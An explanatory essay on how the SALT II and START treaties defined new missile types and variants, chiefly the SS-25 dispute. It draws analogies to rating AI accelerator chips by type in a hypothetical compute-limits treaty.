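# New Type or Variant: Classification Disputes in Arms Control and the Case of AI Chip Product Lines

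## What a treaty means by a type, and what a chip model is

The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited weapons by type. A type is a class of weapons that a treaty treats as one for limits, counting and ratings, such as all Minuteman III missiles or all B-52 bombers. Weapons change during their service lives as engineers fit better motors, guidance or warheads, so a treaty also needs a test for when a changed weapon becomes a new type. Where a treaty bans new types, a state can try to escape the ban by declaring a new missile to be an improved old one, and a state that only meant to improve an old missile can violate the ban by changing it too much. Where a treaty gives each existing type a fixed number of warheads, a state may instead want to declare an improved missile to be a new type, because a new type gets a new number.

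A treaty on AI chips would face the same difficulty. Chip companies sell one design under several names and at several speeds, and renaming a chip costs almost nothing. A limit on a named model could therefore miss identical hardware sold under another name. Nvidia's H20 and Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C are real products that can be used to test the treaty rules.

### The three treaties

President Jimmy Carter and General Secretary Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, in Vienna on June 18, 1979, after the second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. It never entered into force, because Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. According to the Federation of American Scientists' history of the treaty, both governments still promised to observe its terms as long as the other did.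 President Ronald Reagan abandoned that arrangement in May 1986, saying the Soviet Union had broken its commitments. The United States charged, among other things, that the Soviet SS-25 missile was a second new type, when SALT II allowed only one.

START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, did take effect. It capped each side at 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and 6,000 warheads, and it added on-site inspection to monitoring from a distance. It expired on December 5, 2009.

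New START followed in 2010 and entered into force in February 2011. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), it limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments extended it once, and it expired on February 5, 2026. Twelve days later, according to RFE/RL's *New START*, US assistant secretary of state Christopher Yeaw denied that any "gentlemen's agreement" kept its limits in effect.

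### The missile terms

An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, is a land-based ballistic missile with a range of more than 5,500 kilometers. Negotiators chose that figure because it is roughly the shortest distance from the northeastern edge of the mainland United States to the northwestern edge of the mainland Soviet Union. An ICBM's launch-weight is its fully loaded weight at launch.

A reentry vehicle is the part of a missile that survives the fall back through the atmosphere and carries a weapon to its target. The weapon need not be nuclear. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* for START explains that American negotiators deliberately included conventional payloads so that a state could not remove missiles from the count by declaring that they carried no nuclear reentry vehicles.

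Throw-weight is roughly the weight a missile can deliver. SALT II defines it as the combined weight of the reentry vehicles, the devices that release and aim them, and the penetration aids, such as decoys, and their release devices.

National technical means are a state's own instruments for watching the other side from a distance, chiefly satellites and equipment for intercepting telemetry, the radio signals a missile sends to its makers during a test. SALT II relied entirely on them for verification. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's instruments or deliberately conceal things from them. Both sides could encrypt their telemetry, except where encryption impeded verification. This exception mattered most for throw-weight, which analysts cannot determine from photographs. Lowenthal (1982) explained in *The START Proposal*, an analysis for the US Congress, that American analysts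 had to follow a test from launch to reentry and calculate throw-weight from the intercepted signals.

### One item stands for all

Treaties count types because the alternative is to measure every weapon. Many of the missiles at issue carried multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile strike several targets. Lowenthal pointed out that once such a missile is in its silo, an outside observer cannot tell how many reentry vehicles it holds. Inspectors could open the missiles and count, but they would have to inspect the whole force repeatedly. In 1982 Lowenthal judged that the Soviet Union would probably refuse such inspections and that the United States might too.

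Flight tests were much easier to see. Harold Brown, Carter's secretary of defense, told the Senate that a weapon needed 20 to 30 tests before its owner could rely on it, and that the United States could monitor enough of them. So the negotiators adopted the presumption that if one item of a type had shown a capability, every item of that type had it.

The clause on launchers in SALT II's text works in steps:

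1. If a launcher contains or launches an ICBM, it counts as a launcher developed and tested for ICBMs.
2. If one launcher counts that way, so do all launchers of its type.
3. All of them, apart from test and training launchers, then go into the overall total, which SALT II capped at 2,400 and later 2,250 for launchers, bombers and certain air-launched missiles together.

A single launch can thus bring a whole class of launchers under the limit. SALT II's rule for MIRVs followed the same reasoning. A missile type that had flown with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles counted as MIRVed, even if it had also flown with only one. Lowenthal summarizes the rule as "once MIRVed, all MIRVed." For cruise missiles, one test flight beyond 600 kilometers put the whole type in the long-range class. The owner could keep shorter-range missiles out of that class only if they had design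 features that set them apart and that the other side could see from outside.

It also overcounts. Lowenthal worked out what would happen if a new treaty credited every missile with the largest number of reentry vehicles its type had ever tested:

| Missile | Number | Most tested | Deployed with | Count as deployed | Count at tested maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (US) | 550 | 7 | 3 | 1,650 | 3,850 |
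| Poseidon (US) | 320 | 14 | 9–10 | 2,880–3,200 | 4,480 |
| SS-18 (Soviet) | 308 | 14 | 1, 8 or 10 | 2,108 | 4,312 |

The proposal then under discussion allowed each side 5,000 warheads on all its missiles, so either the Minuteman or the Poseidon force would have used up most of the American allowance on paper. Lowenthal also noted that if a missile counts as carrying seven reentry vehicles anyway, its owner has a reason to load all seven. SALT II had dealt with the Minuteman through a side promise by the United States not to test or deploy it with more than three. Lowenthal doubted that either side would accept such a promise once the arsenals were smaller and cheating brought a greater advantage.

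Counting by type also assumes that an observer can tell one type from another. The Soviet SS-16, an ICBM, appeared to share components with the SS-20, a shorter-range missile outside SALT II's limits. FAS records that the United States sought a ban on the SS-16 because the two missiles would have been very difficult to tell apart once deployed. The Soviet Union agreed not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16.

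Better access later let the parties relax the presumption. Under New START, which provided for on-site inspections, they counted the warheads actually on their deployed missiles. They still counted each bomber as one warhead, whatever it carried.

### What a chip model is

An AI accelerator is a chip built to run the arithmetic of AI models. Its manufacture has two stages, which SIA (2025), the trade association of the US semiconductor industry, calls wafer fabrication and back-end assembly, test and packaging. The first stage produces a disc of processed silicon, which the manufacturer cuts into pieces called dies. In the second stage, the manufacturer mounts one or more of these dies, which do the computing, on a common base and adds the outside connections to make a package. Large accelerators usually have high-bandwidth memory in the same package, made of stacks of memory dies placed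 beside the computing die so that data can move between them quickly.

A model name normally refers to the finished package. A package can contain two computing dies, so a treaty drafter has to choose whether to count it as one chip or two. A similar question arose in START for missiles stored in separate stages. Under the treaty text that Equipo Nizkor reproduces, the first stage of such a missile counts as a whole missile of its type. A similar rule for chips would count each die, wherever it ended up.

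The usual official measure of a chip's speed comes from US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs them, defined total processing performance, or TPP, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. For a chip with several processing units, TPP is the sum over all of them. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, so in practice one can multiply the peak speed on the data sheet by the bit length. Nvidia's H200, for example, performs 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to *BIS Reverses Course*,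 an article from the data-center services company Introl. Its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832.

Multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different precisions comparable. A chip that does 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and one that does 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800, which was the main control threshold in the 2023 rule. If a chip scores differently at different precisions, its highest score counts. BIS assumes that the peak rate is the highest the manufacturer claims in its literature. TPP is therefore based on a published claim about the product as sold, and a die may be able to do more than the product built from it.

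TPP also leaves out memory, which can limit a fast chip's performance. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which made some sales to China possible, therefore sets two limits, a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Formulas of this kind are unlikely to last forever. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced an earlier US measure partly because that measure arguably understated the performance of one family of supercomputers relative to another. Critics of the old measure had suggested alternatives ranging from counting processors to including memory and interconnect speeds, but each raised its own definitional problems or placed more demands on vendors.

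### What a per-type rating would do

A compute treaty could limit the total computing power a state holds without testing every chip. The parties would agree on a rating for each chip type, which is the amount of computing power each chip of that type counts for. They would multiply each rating by the number of chips of that type and add up the results. With TPP as the unit, 10,000 H200s would count for about 158 million. Inspectors would then have the manageable job of identifying each chip's type and counting the chips.

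START used the word "warhead" in this way. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* stresses that a warhead in the treaty is a unit of account and never a physical object. The treaty attributed a certain number of warheads to each deployed missile, regardless of what the missile actually carried.

US export rules already contain small versions of the idea. The February 2025 text of BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) let exporters send a single recipient chips worth up to 26.9 million TPP a year, equivalent to 1,699 H200s. The 2026 rule on China caps exports of a product at half the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States. Because both totals count the same chip, its TPP rating cancels out and the cap becomes a ratio of units. The cap therefore depends heavily on what counts as "the same" product, which BIS defines by five figures: TPP,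 two kinds of bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power use. An independent laboratory must confirm the chips' capabilities before each shipment, and it may test a sample to represent the batch, much as one launcher stood for the rest under SALT II.

When a treaty rates chips by type, a state can gain by relabeling them. If it could rename its H200s as a type rated at 4,000, each chip would use up about a quarter as much of its allowance, with no change in the hardware. The parties would also have to settle the Minuteman question of whether to rate a chip by what its silicon could do or by what the product does as sold. Rating the silicon is safer against hidden capacity, but it would remove much of the reason to sell a weaker version, since the weaker chip would use up just as much of its owner's allowance.

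### Where international AI limits stand

No treaty limits AI chips or computing power, so applying the missile rules to them means reasoning by analogy from treaty texts and published hardware data. Governments discussed AI often in the second half of 2026, but mostly issues other than hardware. In September, President Donald Trump rejected an industry proposal to slow the development of the most advanced models. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the executive behind the proposal conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might not be achievable. Later that month, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

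The United States and China have opened AI channels of their own. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported plans for a first meeting by November, and *China and US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) described an agreed line for handling AI-related incidents. In November, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government explained how that would work.

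The industry's own proposals concern what models can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on common capability limits and keep to them until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) wants such limits to become a global agreement, but leaves open what the limits would be, how to measure them and who would monitor compliance. Fauchet also expects that any standard would need revisiting within a year or two.

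## The SS-25 and SALT II's five percent test

SALT II, signed in 1979, restricted new missiles far more than existing ones, so its negotiators had to define "new" in terms that each side could check from a distance. They chose six features of a missile and set a five percent margin for four of them. In February 1983, the Soviet Union began testing a missile it described as a modernized SS-13. The United States came to call it a forbidden new type, and the two governments were still arguing about it when President Reagan gave up the treaty in 1986.

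### The test in Article IV(9)

Article IV(9) of SALT II barred both sides from flight-testing or deploying new types of ICBM, except that each could have one new type of light ICBM (Federation of American Scientists, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1979). "Light" meant no heavier, in launch-weight or throw-weight, than the heaviest light ICBM that either side had deployed when Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty. A type was new if nobody had flight-tested it by May 1, 1979.

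The date alone could not settle whether a redesigned missile was still the old type, so the two sides also agreed on how to compare a missile with those flown by that date. Any one of these changes made it a new type:

| Feature | Change that made a missile new |
|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any change |
| Propellant of any stage | Liquid to solid, or solid to liquid |
| Length | More than 5 percent |
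| Largest diameter | More than 5 percent |
| Launch-weight | More than 5 percent |
| Throw-weight | More than 5 percent |

A missile that matched its predecessor in five of these respects still counted as new if its throw-weight was six percent greater. The margin applied to decreases too, so a missile that was six percent smaller also counted as new.

The list omits guidance, accuracy, explosive power and the kind of launcher. Engineers could therefore rebuild almost all of a missile's interior and still keep it in the old class, as long as its size and weights stayed close to the original. In a March 1984 analysis of the dispute, the Federation of American Scientists quoted an American official who expected the Soviets to make "endless, elegant modifications within a strict set of parameters."

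Each side was allowed one new type, which had separate rules because a missile's design changes during development. Every missile of that type had to have the same number of stages, and the same kind of propellant in each stage, as the first one launched. The four measurements could change until the 25th launch, or the last launch before deployment if that came earlier. They were then fixed, and later missiles could differ from them by no more than five percent. During the last twelve launches before they were fixed, no two values of the same measurement could differ by more than ten percent. The side developing the missile also had to tell the other side the dates of the first launch and of the fixing of the measurements.

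For the missiles that existed in 1979, the negotiators recorded the largest number of reentry vehicles that each MIRVed type had flown with, but Article IV(9) and its understandings do not give the lengths, diameters or weights needed as a baseline for the five percent test. Each government had to establish the other's baseline values through its own intelligence.

### How the negotiators arrived at five percent

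According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Carter administration at first tried to ban all modifications of ICBMs, including changes to guidance systems and reentry vehicles. The Soviets objected, and so did the US Defense Department, which was planning its own improvements, such as maneuverable reentry vehicles. It also became clear that aerial photography and remote monitoring would have trouble detecting changes smaller than five percent. The two delegations agreed on the substance of the five percent rule in 1978. The figure seems to be based more on what the instruments could measure than on any judgment about how much change would matter in a war.

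The allowance of one new type came out of a different bargain, in which each side tried to protect its own next missile and block the other's. The United States first proposed a ban on all new ICBMs, then proposed allowing each side one new MIRVed missile, which would have protected its planned MX. The Soviets wanted the exception to cover only a single-warhead missile, because they were planning one to replace the aging SS-11 and wanted to stop the MX. They later said they could accept a total ban, but by then the United States no longer wanted one. The compromise let each side choose what its one new light missile would be. In the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), Ralph Earle, a member of the American negotiating team, called the restriction only "a gesture" toward the limits on quality that Washington had hoped for.

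After the delegations settled on five percent, the Soviets suggested applying it only to increases. This would have let a state develop smaller missiles without restriction. American analysts suspected that the Soviets wanted to be able to develop a medium-sized MIRVed missile and a new single-warhead one. The final text applies the limit to decreases too, with an exception called the Third Common Understanding.

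The exception let a state fly or deploy an old missile with fewer reentry vehicles or penetration aids than the most it had carried by May 1979, even if the missile's weight fell by more than five percent. Suppose a missile had flown with ten reentry vehicles of 200 kilograms each and 2,000 kilograms of other equipment that counted as throw-weight. If its owner deployed it with four reentry vehicles, its throw-weight would fall from 4,000 to 2,800 kilograms, a drop of 30 percent, and it would still be the old type. The owner could also load less propellant to suit the lighter payload. The whole decrease had to come from the missing reentry vehicles, penetration aids and propellant, so a state could not use the exception to build a smaller missile. A parallel clause applied the same exception to the new type each side was permitted.

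The reasoning is that a missile flown with a light load can carry a heavy one again, much as a chip sold with part of its circuitry switched off still contains that circuitry. But the exception did not help the Soviet case on the SS-25, because the older SS-13 already carried a single reentry vehicle and the Americans were objecting to an increase in throw-weight.

### Two missiles from Plesetsk

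In late October 1982 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-24 from its Plesetsk test center and told the United States that this was its one permitted new type. Timbie (1985), in *The SS–X–24 and SS–X–25*, a memorandum to the deputy secretary of state, described a medium-sized, solid-fuel missile with ten reentry vehicles, roughly comparable to the American MX but less accurate. Timbie expected the Soviets to put it in silos and probably on trains as well. The X in the names means the missile is not yet operational.

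On February 8, 1983, the Soviets launched a different missile, the SS-25, from Plesetsk. It was small, with three solid-fuel stages and one reentry vehicle, and was designed for road-mobile launchers. Timbie compared it to the American Minuteman II. The Soviets at first offered no formal explanation of its status. When the Americans asked, the Soviets replied that it was a permitted modernization of the SS-13.

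The Soviets had few other candidates for the SS-25's predecessor, which had to be a three-stage solid-fuel missile. Timbie listed three earlier Soviet solid-fuel missiles of similar size, the SS-13, SS-16 and SS-20. SALT II prohibited the SS-16 by name, and the SS-20 lacked the range of an ICBM.

The SS-13 was an obscure missile by then. The Soviets had first tested it in 1965 and deployed it between 1967 and 1969, with a warhead of about one megaton. Trouble with its guidance system and solid-fuel motor held back its development, and they deployed only 60. The Federation of American Scientists thought that the Soviet negotiators drafting SALT II had probably already planned to use the SS-13 as a loophole. The evidence is circumstantial, chiefly the Soviets' late attempt to exempt smaller missiles. The federation's criticism of the American negotiators is easier to support. The Americans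 could have listed the Soviet missiles eligible for modernization, and their insistence on banning the SS-16 shows that they knew how to single out one missile.

The American accusation became firmer over two years. Early in 1983, administration officials said privately that the SS-25 differed substantially from the SS-13 in size and throw-weight. After an interagency review that March, Reagan said publicly that it was difficult to get "hard and fast evidence" of a treaty violation. In January 1984 the administration called the missile a probable violation of the new-type rule. A year later it dropped the word "probable". In a message to Congress on February 1, 1985, Reagan stated that the Soviet Union had violated the provision against more than one new type (Reagan Library, 1985).

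In March 1985 Timbie gave throw-weight as the only basis for the US objection. Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary, passed the memorandum on to Secretary of State George Shultz with a note that there was "considerable confusion on this subject." That autumn Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, made a simpler argument about the SS-25: "It doesn't look anything like the SS-13," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact*. Appearance was not one of the treaty's criteria. It would have mattered only if the two missiles differed by more than five percent in length or diameter, which would have been easier to prove from photographs than a difference in throw-weight.

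In June 1986 the Washington Post reported that, according to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 percent greater than the SS-13's, ten times the permitted margin. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the United States had underestimated the SS-13 and overestimated the SS-25, citing technicalities that the Americans rejected. The Soviet Union did not disclose either missile's specifications.

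### How wrong the American estimates had to be

The ratio between the American throw-weight estimates is enough to work out what Akhromeyev's reply required. If 100 represents the estimate for the SS-13, 150 represents the estimate for the SS-25. To count as a modernized SS-13, the SS-25 could have at most 1.05 times the SS-13's throw-weight. So if the SS-25 estimate was right, the SS-13's true throw-weight had to be at least 150 ÷ 1.05, or about 143, which is 43 percent above the American estimate.

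If the mistake was entirely in the SS-25 estimate, that missile's true figure had to be 105 or less, which is 30 percent below the American number. Akhromeyev alleged both mistakes, and together they could be smaller:

| Where the American error lay | SS-13 throw-weight | SS-25 throw-weight |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 100 | 150 |
| SS-13 only | 143 | 150 |
| SS-25 only | 100 | 105 |
| Both, by the same percentage | 118 | 124 |

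If the two estimates were equally wrong, each would have to be off by about 18 percent, one too low and the other too high. That is easier to believe than an error of 43 percent, although both errors would have to favor the American case.

The weakest part of that case was the data on the SS-13. The Federation of American Scientists wrote that the United States had never obtained complete launch-weight and throw-weight figures for this missile, which dated from a time of less effective surveillance. Officials had conceded these gaps. The federation concluded that the SS-25 could not be considered a violation without conclusive evidence of a difference of more than five percent, even if the Soviets had broken the spirit of the agreement.

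That judgment dates from March 1984, when the SS-25 had flown only four or five times. Later flights gave American analysts a better chance to measure the new missile, which may help explain why the administration became more confident, but those flights could not fill gaps in the records from the 1960s. Moscow knew both throw-weights and refused to publish them. Its refusal doesn't prove that the American estimates were right, but it left Akhromeyev's reply without numbers to support it. The federation itself expected a missile of 1983 to differ significantly from one of the mid-1960s. The American finding therefore seems more likely to be correct than the Soviet denial, though the public evidence was not precise enough to prove it.

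Some analysts suggested that the SS-25 could also be defended as a version of the SS-24, the permitted new type. That type could still change until its 25th launch, so the SS-25 might have passed as an early variation. The federation dismissed this because the Soviets had tied the SS-25 to the SS-13. Even without that link, all missiles of the new type had to agree within five percent by deployment, and it is hard to see how a medium-sized missile with ten reentry vehicles and a small one with only one could have done so.

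### The weight of the reentry vehicle

The United States made a second charge about the SS-25, under a rule attached to Article IV(10). The rule covered missiles of types flown by May 1979 that carried a single reentry vehicle and a device for aiming it. The reentry vehicle on such a missile had to account for at least half of the throw-weight.

The rule was meant to stop a state from building a single-warhead missile with spare capacity and later adding warheads. On most Soviet and American missiles, the reentry vehicles made up about half the throw-weight. The rest was mainly the bus, the maneuvering stage that releases reentry vehicles toward their targets, along with its guidance and propellant. If one reentry vehicle already takes up half the throw-weight, little is left for a second.

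American intelligence reportedly estimated that the SS-25's reentry vehicle made up 40 to 50 percent of the missile's throw-weight, and the administration directly accused the Soviet Union of a violation. The Soviets answered that the true figure was above 50 percent and implied that they had replaced the reentry vehicle with a lighter instrument package on test flights. The Federation of American Scientists thought four or five flights were too few for the United States to judge whether this was true.

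The reentry-vehicle charge depended on the Soviet classification of the missile, because the 50 percent rule covers only types flown by May 1979. If the SS-25 was a modernized SS-13, its reentry vehicle had to meet the rule; otherwise it was a second new type, and the Soviets could not fly it at all. By American measurements they were in breach either way, but strictly speaking of only one provision, depending on the classification. The charge also had a practical advantage for Washington, which could make it without knowing what the SS-13 had weighed.

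Administration officials wondered whether the Soviets would invoke a neighboring clause, which set a much looser rule for missiles without an aiming device, or bus. The single reentry vehicle on such a missile only had to weigh as much as the lightest one on any of the same side's MIRVed ICBMs. The old SS-13 had no bus, so the Soviets could have argued that the SS-25, as a modernized SS-13, fell under the same rule. But the clause seems to refer to the equipment of the missile actually flown, and the SS-25 had a bus. The Soviets never made the argument.

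A reentry vehicle that made up 40 percent of a missile's throw-weight, rather than 50, would still leave little room for a second. If the throw-weight were 1,000 kilograms, the reentry vehicle would weigh 400 kilograms, and another of the same weight would leave only 200 kilograms for the bus and everything else. The federation concluded that the Soviets probably could not add even one. Its estimate may not hold for lighter reentry vehicles, and American officials did come to expect a version with several. In a secret 1987 directive, now in the State Department's *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Reagan predicted that within three years the Soviets would flight-test an SS-25 that could have a MIRVed payload. That would have been a new version, so the prediction is not evidence that the original missile had room for more warheads.

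### Encryption as an obstacle to classification

Both American charges rested on weights that analysts had to calculate from telemetry. A test missile sent its data over some 40 to 60 channels, according to the Washington Post, and the Soviets had been encoding some of them since the mid-1970s. American negotiators wanted to restrict the practice, but for years their government barred them from saying "telemetry" because the ability to intercept it was secret. They argued instead for limits on "deliberate concealment measures". Eventually a Soviet negotiator used the word, and the two sides could discuss the subject openly.

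The United States never proposed to ban encryption entirely because its negotiators were sure the Soviets would refuse. The resulting standard forbade encryption only when it impeded verification, and officials of both the Carter and Reagan administrations conceded that applying it was a "judgment call". The Soviets reportedly increased their encryption sharply around 1981. Earle's "subjective view" was that they did so once the United States made clear it would not ratify SALT II and would only refrain from undercutting it. American officials said the encryption was heaviest on the SS-25. Moscow maintained that the encryption was within the permitted range.

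Satellites could still observe a missile's length and diameter, two of the six features in the treaty's test, but encryption hid its throw-weight, the feature on which the two sides disagreed. The treaty left open the possibility that a state could disguise a new type as an old one by copying the old missile's dimensions and encrypting the data on its payload. Nothing in the public record proves that the Soviets planned to do this.

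The Americans were to blame for some of the missing data. The Federation of American Scientists reported that US surveillance ships in the Bering Sea, near where the missiles came down, were not operating during at least one SS-25 test. The Federation advised the administration to press for less encryption on future flights so that both sides could establish the weight of the reentry vehicle.

American secrecy made it even harder for outsiders to judge the dispute. A newspaper story by Gertz (1986) reported that the government had omitted an alleged throw-weight violation by another Soviet missile from its public report because detecting it had involved sensitive equipment. Publishing the calculations would have helped the Soviets learn what the United States could intercept.

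Reagan (1987) told Congress in March 1987, in *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, that "extensive" encryption had impeded verification of key provisions. His secret directive on the same subject described "almost total encryption." If that stronger description was accurate, the encryption charge was better founded than the new-type charge, because it could be judged without knowing anything about the SS-13. SALT II made throw-weight part of the definition of a type, and a state that encodes nearly all of its telemetry prevents the other side from checking throw-weight.

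### What Moscow declared under START

Under START, both governments accepted the initial throw-weight listed for each existing type of missile, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, a commentary on the treaty's data exchange. Each side also exhibited its missiles so that the other could measure them and check the technical data.

The treaty text, in the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (1991), lists the SS-13 and the SS-25 as separate existing types. Their Soviet names, RS-12 and RS-12M, differ by a single letter. The listing means that Moscow was willing to have the missiles counted separately once there was no ban to avoid. It is not a Soviet admission that the SS-25 was a new type under SALT II, because START had its own definitions and looser thresholds for a new type.

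The State Department's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2005) lists 306 deployed Russian SS-25s with a combined throw-weight of 367.2 metric tons, or 1,200 kilograms each. Under START, an existing missile's throw-weight figure could rise by no more than 21 percent after the treaty began, and the parties rounded to the nearest 50 kilograms. An initial figure of 950 kilograms could have risen to only about 1,150. If Russia kept to the rule, the SS-25's initial figure must therefore have been between 1,000 and 1,200 kilograms.

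The Soviet claim of the 1980s holds only if the SS-25's throw-weight exceeded the SS-13's by no more than five percent. The SS-13's throw-weight must then have been at least 952 kilograms if the SS-25's was originally 1,000, or at least 1,143 if it was 1,200. Russia had no SS-13s deployed in 2005, so their total throw-weight in that year's data is zero, and the figure for a single missile cannot be calculated from it. The 2005 data therefore cannot confirm or refute the American finding of a 50 percent difference.

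Even a full set of START numbers would not convert directly into SALT II's terms, because the two treaties measure throw-weight differently. SALT II adds up particular items according to their purpose, while START bases its count on what separates from the missile. Under START's *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-weight*, the throw-weight of an ordinary missile is the payload of its final stage. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Throw-weight Protocol* explains that this includes everything that separates from the stage near the end of powered flight, even telemetry equipment. The parties excluded the protective nose shroud at Soviet insistence.

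START also defines a missile's official throw-weight as the greatest that its type has shown in any flight test, so flying a light payload once does not lower it. For a new type, the figure must also be at least as large as the payload the missile could carry 11,000 kilometers, which its owner calculates under agreed assumptions, so the owner cannot get a low rating by testing only with light loads.

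Under another START rule, the first seven flights of a new type normally do not count toward its throw-weight. According to the US analysis of the protocol, the rule partly compensates for a Soviet practice of carrying extra telemetry packages on early tests. So the Soviets were right that a payload on an early flight may not represent the finished missile. But those packages added weight, whereas the Soviet explanation for the SS-25 required an instrument package lighter than the reentry vehicle it replaced.

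START defined terms in more detail, but the arguments continued. The treaty counts the weight of a missile's last stage as part of its throw-weight if that stage itself releases several reentry vehicles. The Americans believed that both sides had written this rule for one missile, the Soviet submarine-launched SS-N-23. Late in the talks, with the wording largely settled, the Soviets said they had no missile of that design. The United States let them calculate the SS-N-23's throw-weight in the ordinary way but reserved the right to challenge similar future missiles. In 1991, the Soviets also resisted using throw-weight to define a new type at all. Edward Rowny, a veteran American arms negotiator, recalled that dispute in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* and called throw-weight the best measure of a weapon's potential capability.

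### Deployment and the end of SALT II

The two sides agreed on figures five years too late for SALT II. In 1985 the Soviet Union told the United States that it was deploying the SS-25. That October, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger confirmed the deployment and called it "an unquestionable violation". By June 1986 he counted 72 deployed missiles, each of which the United States considered a separate violation.

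The military case against the SS-25 was less clear-cut than the legal one. A missile that moves by truck is hard to destroy in a first strike, so its owner has less reason to launch it early in a crisis. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that many American officials and analysts favored moving toward mobile, single-warhead missiles, including the Scowcroft Commission, which had advised Reagan on nuclear forces. The Federation saw no foreseeable threat to American security in the SS-25.

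The United States was also developing a missile of this kind, the Midgetman. The treaty permitted each side one new type, and the American one was the MX, so the Midgetman would have been a second. American officials told the Washington Post that the program did not violate the treaty because it was still far from a flight test. They were right, since Article IV(9) restricts flight-testing and deployment but not design work. The federation nevertheless saw the two programs as a sign that the administration intended to ignore the one-new-type rule by the late 1980s. SALT II would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it, so a Midgetman test after that date would have broken only a promise to keep observing the treaty.

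The two governments discussed the SS-25 in high-level meetings and in the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body that handled compliance questions, but did not reach agreement. In June 1985 Reagan gave the Soviets more time to correct what the United States considered violations. On May 27, 1986, he announced that American decisions about nuclear forces would no longer follow SALT II's limits. In the 1987 report to Congress, he gave the pattern of Soviet noncompliance as the main reason. The SS-25 was only part of that pattern, which also included encryption, an excess of missiles and bombers, and a radar at Krasnoyarsk that the United States considered a violation of a separate treaty on missile defenses.

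The commission held a special session in July 1986 at the Soviets' request. The Americans offered to keep no more missiles and bombers, and no more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviets had, as long as the threat did not change significantly. They also proposed an interim arrangement of mutual restraint, which the Soviets rejected. The United States stayed within SALT II's numerical limits until November 28, 1986, when it deployed its 131st heavy bomber equipped for cruise missiles.

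## How START separated variants from new types

START, signed on July 31, 1991, allowed both sides to develop new types of missile, which SALT II had mostly forbidden. It counted each existing type as carrying a fixed number of warheads, and each new type would get its own number. A state that wanted more warheads on a missile therefore benefited from calling it a new type, whereas under SALT II the Soviet Union had needed to call the SS-25 an existing type. START defined a new type more strictly than SALT II had. It also created a middle category, the variant, for a missile that had changed noticeably but still belonged to its old type.

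### The three tiers

The treaty's glossary, the U.S. State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, lists the differences that make a missile a new type. A missile qualifies if it differs in at least one of these ways from every type the parties have already declared.

| Feature | New type under SALT II | New type under START |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any change | Any change |
| Propellant of any stage | Liquid to solid, or solid to liquid | Liquid to solid, or solid to liquid |
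| Launch-weight | More than 5 percent | 10 percent or more |
| Length of missile | More than 5 percent | 10 percent or more, without the front section |
| Length of first stage | Not used | 10 percent or more |
| Diameter | More than 5 percent, at the widest point | 5 percent or more, at the first stage |
| Throw-weight | More than 5 percent | A rise of 21 percent or more, if first-stage length also changes by 5 percent or more |

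START measures a missile's length without the front section, which holds the reentry vehicles, so an owner cannot create a new type by fitting a longer nose. For throw-weight, only an increase counts, and it makes a missile a new type only if the length of the first stage has also changed by at least 5 percent.

A missile that differs from others of its type by less than these thresholds can be a variant. Under the 25th statement in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements*, a missile must be declared a variant if one of its dimensions differs by more than 3 percent from that of another missile of its type, but by too little to make it a new type. If the difference is smaller than 3 percent, the owner may choose whether to declare a variant. The rule mentions only dimensions, so a change in weight alone does not seem to require a declaration.

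Suppose a missile is 20 meters long without its front section. Its owner can choose whether to declare a 20.4-meter model (2 percent longer) a variant. The owner must declare a 21-meter model (5 percent longer) a variant, and a 22-meter model (10 percent longer) is a new type. A variant keeps the legal status of its type, including the number of warheads. It must also be distinguishable from the rest of the type, meaning the other side can confirm the difference by satellite or on inspection.

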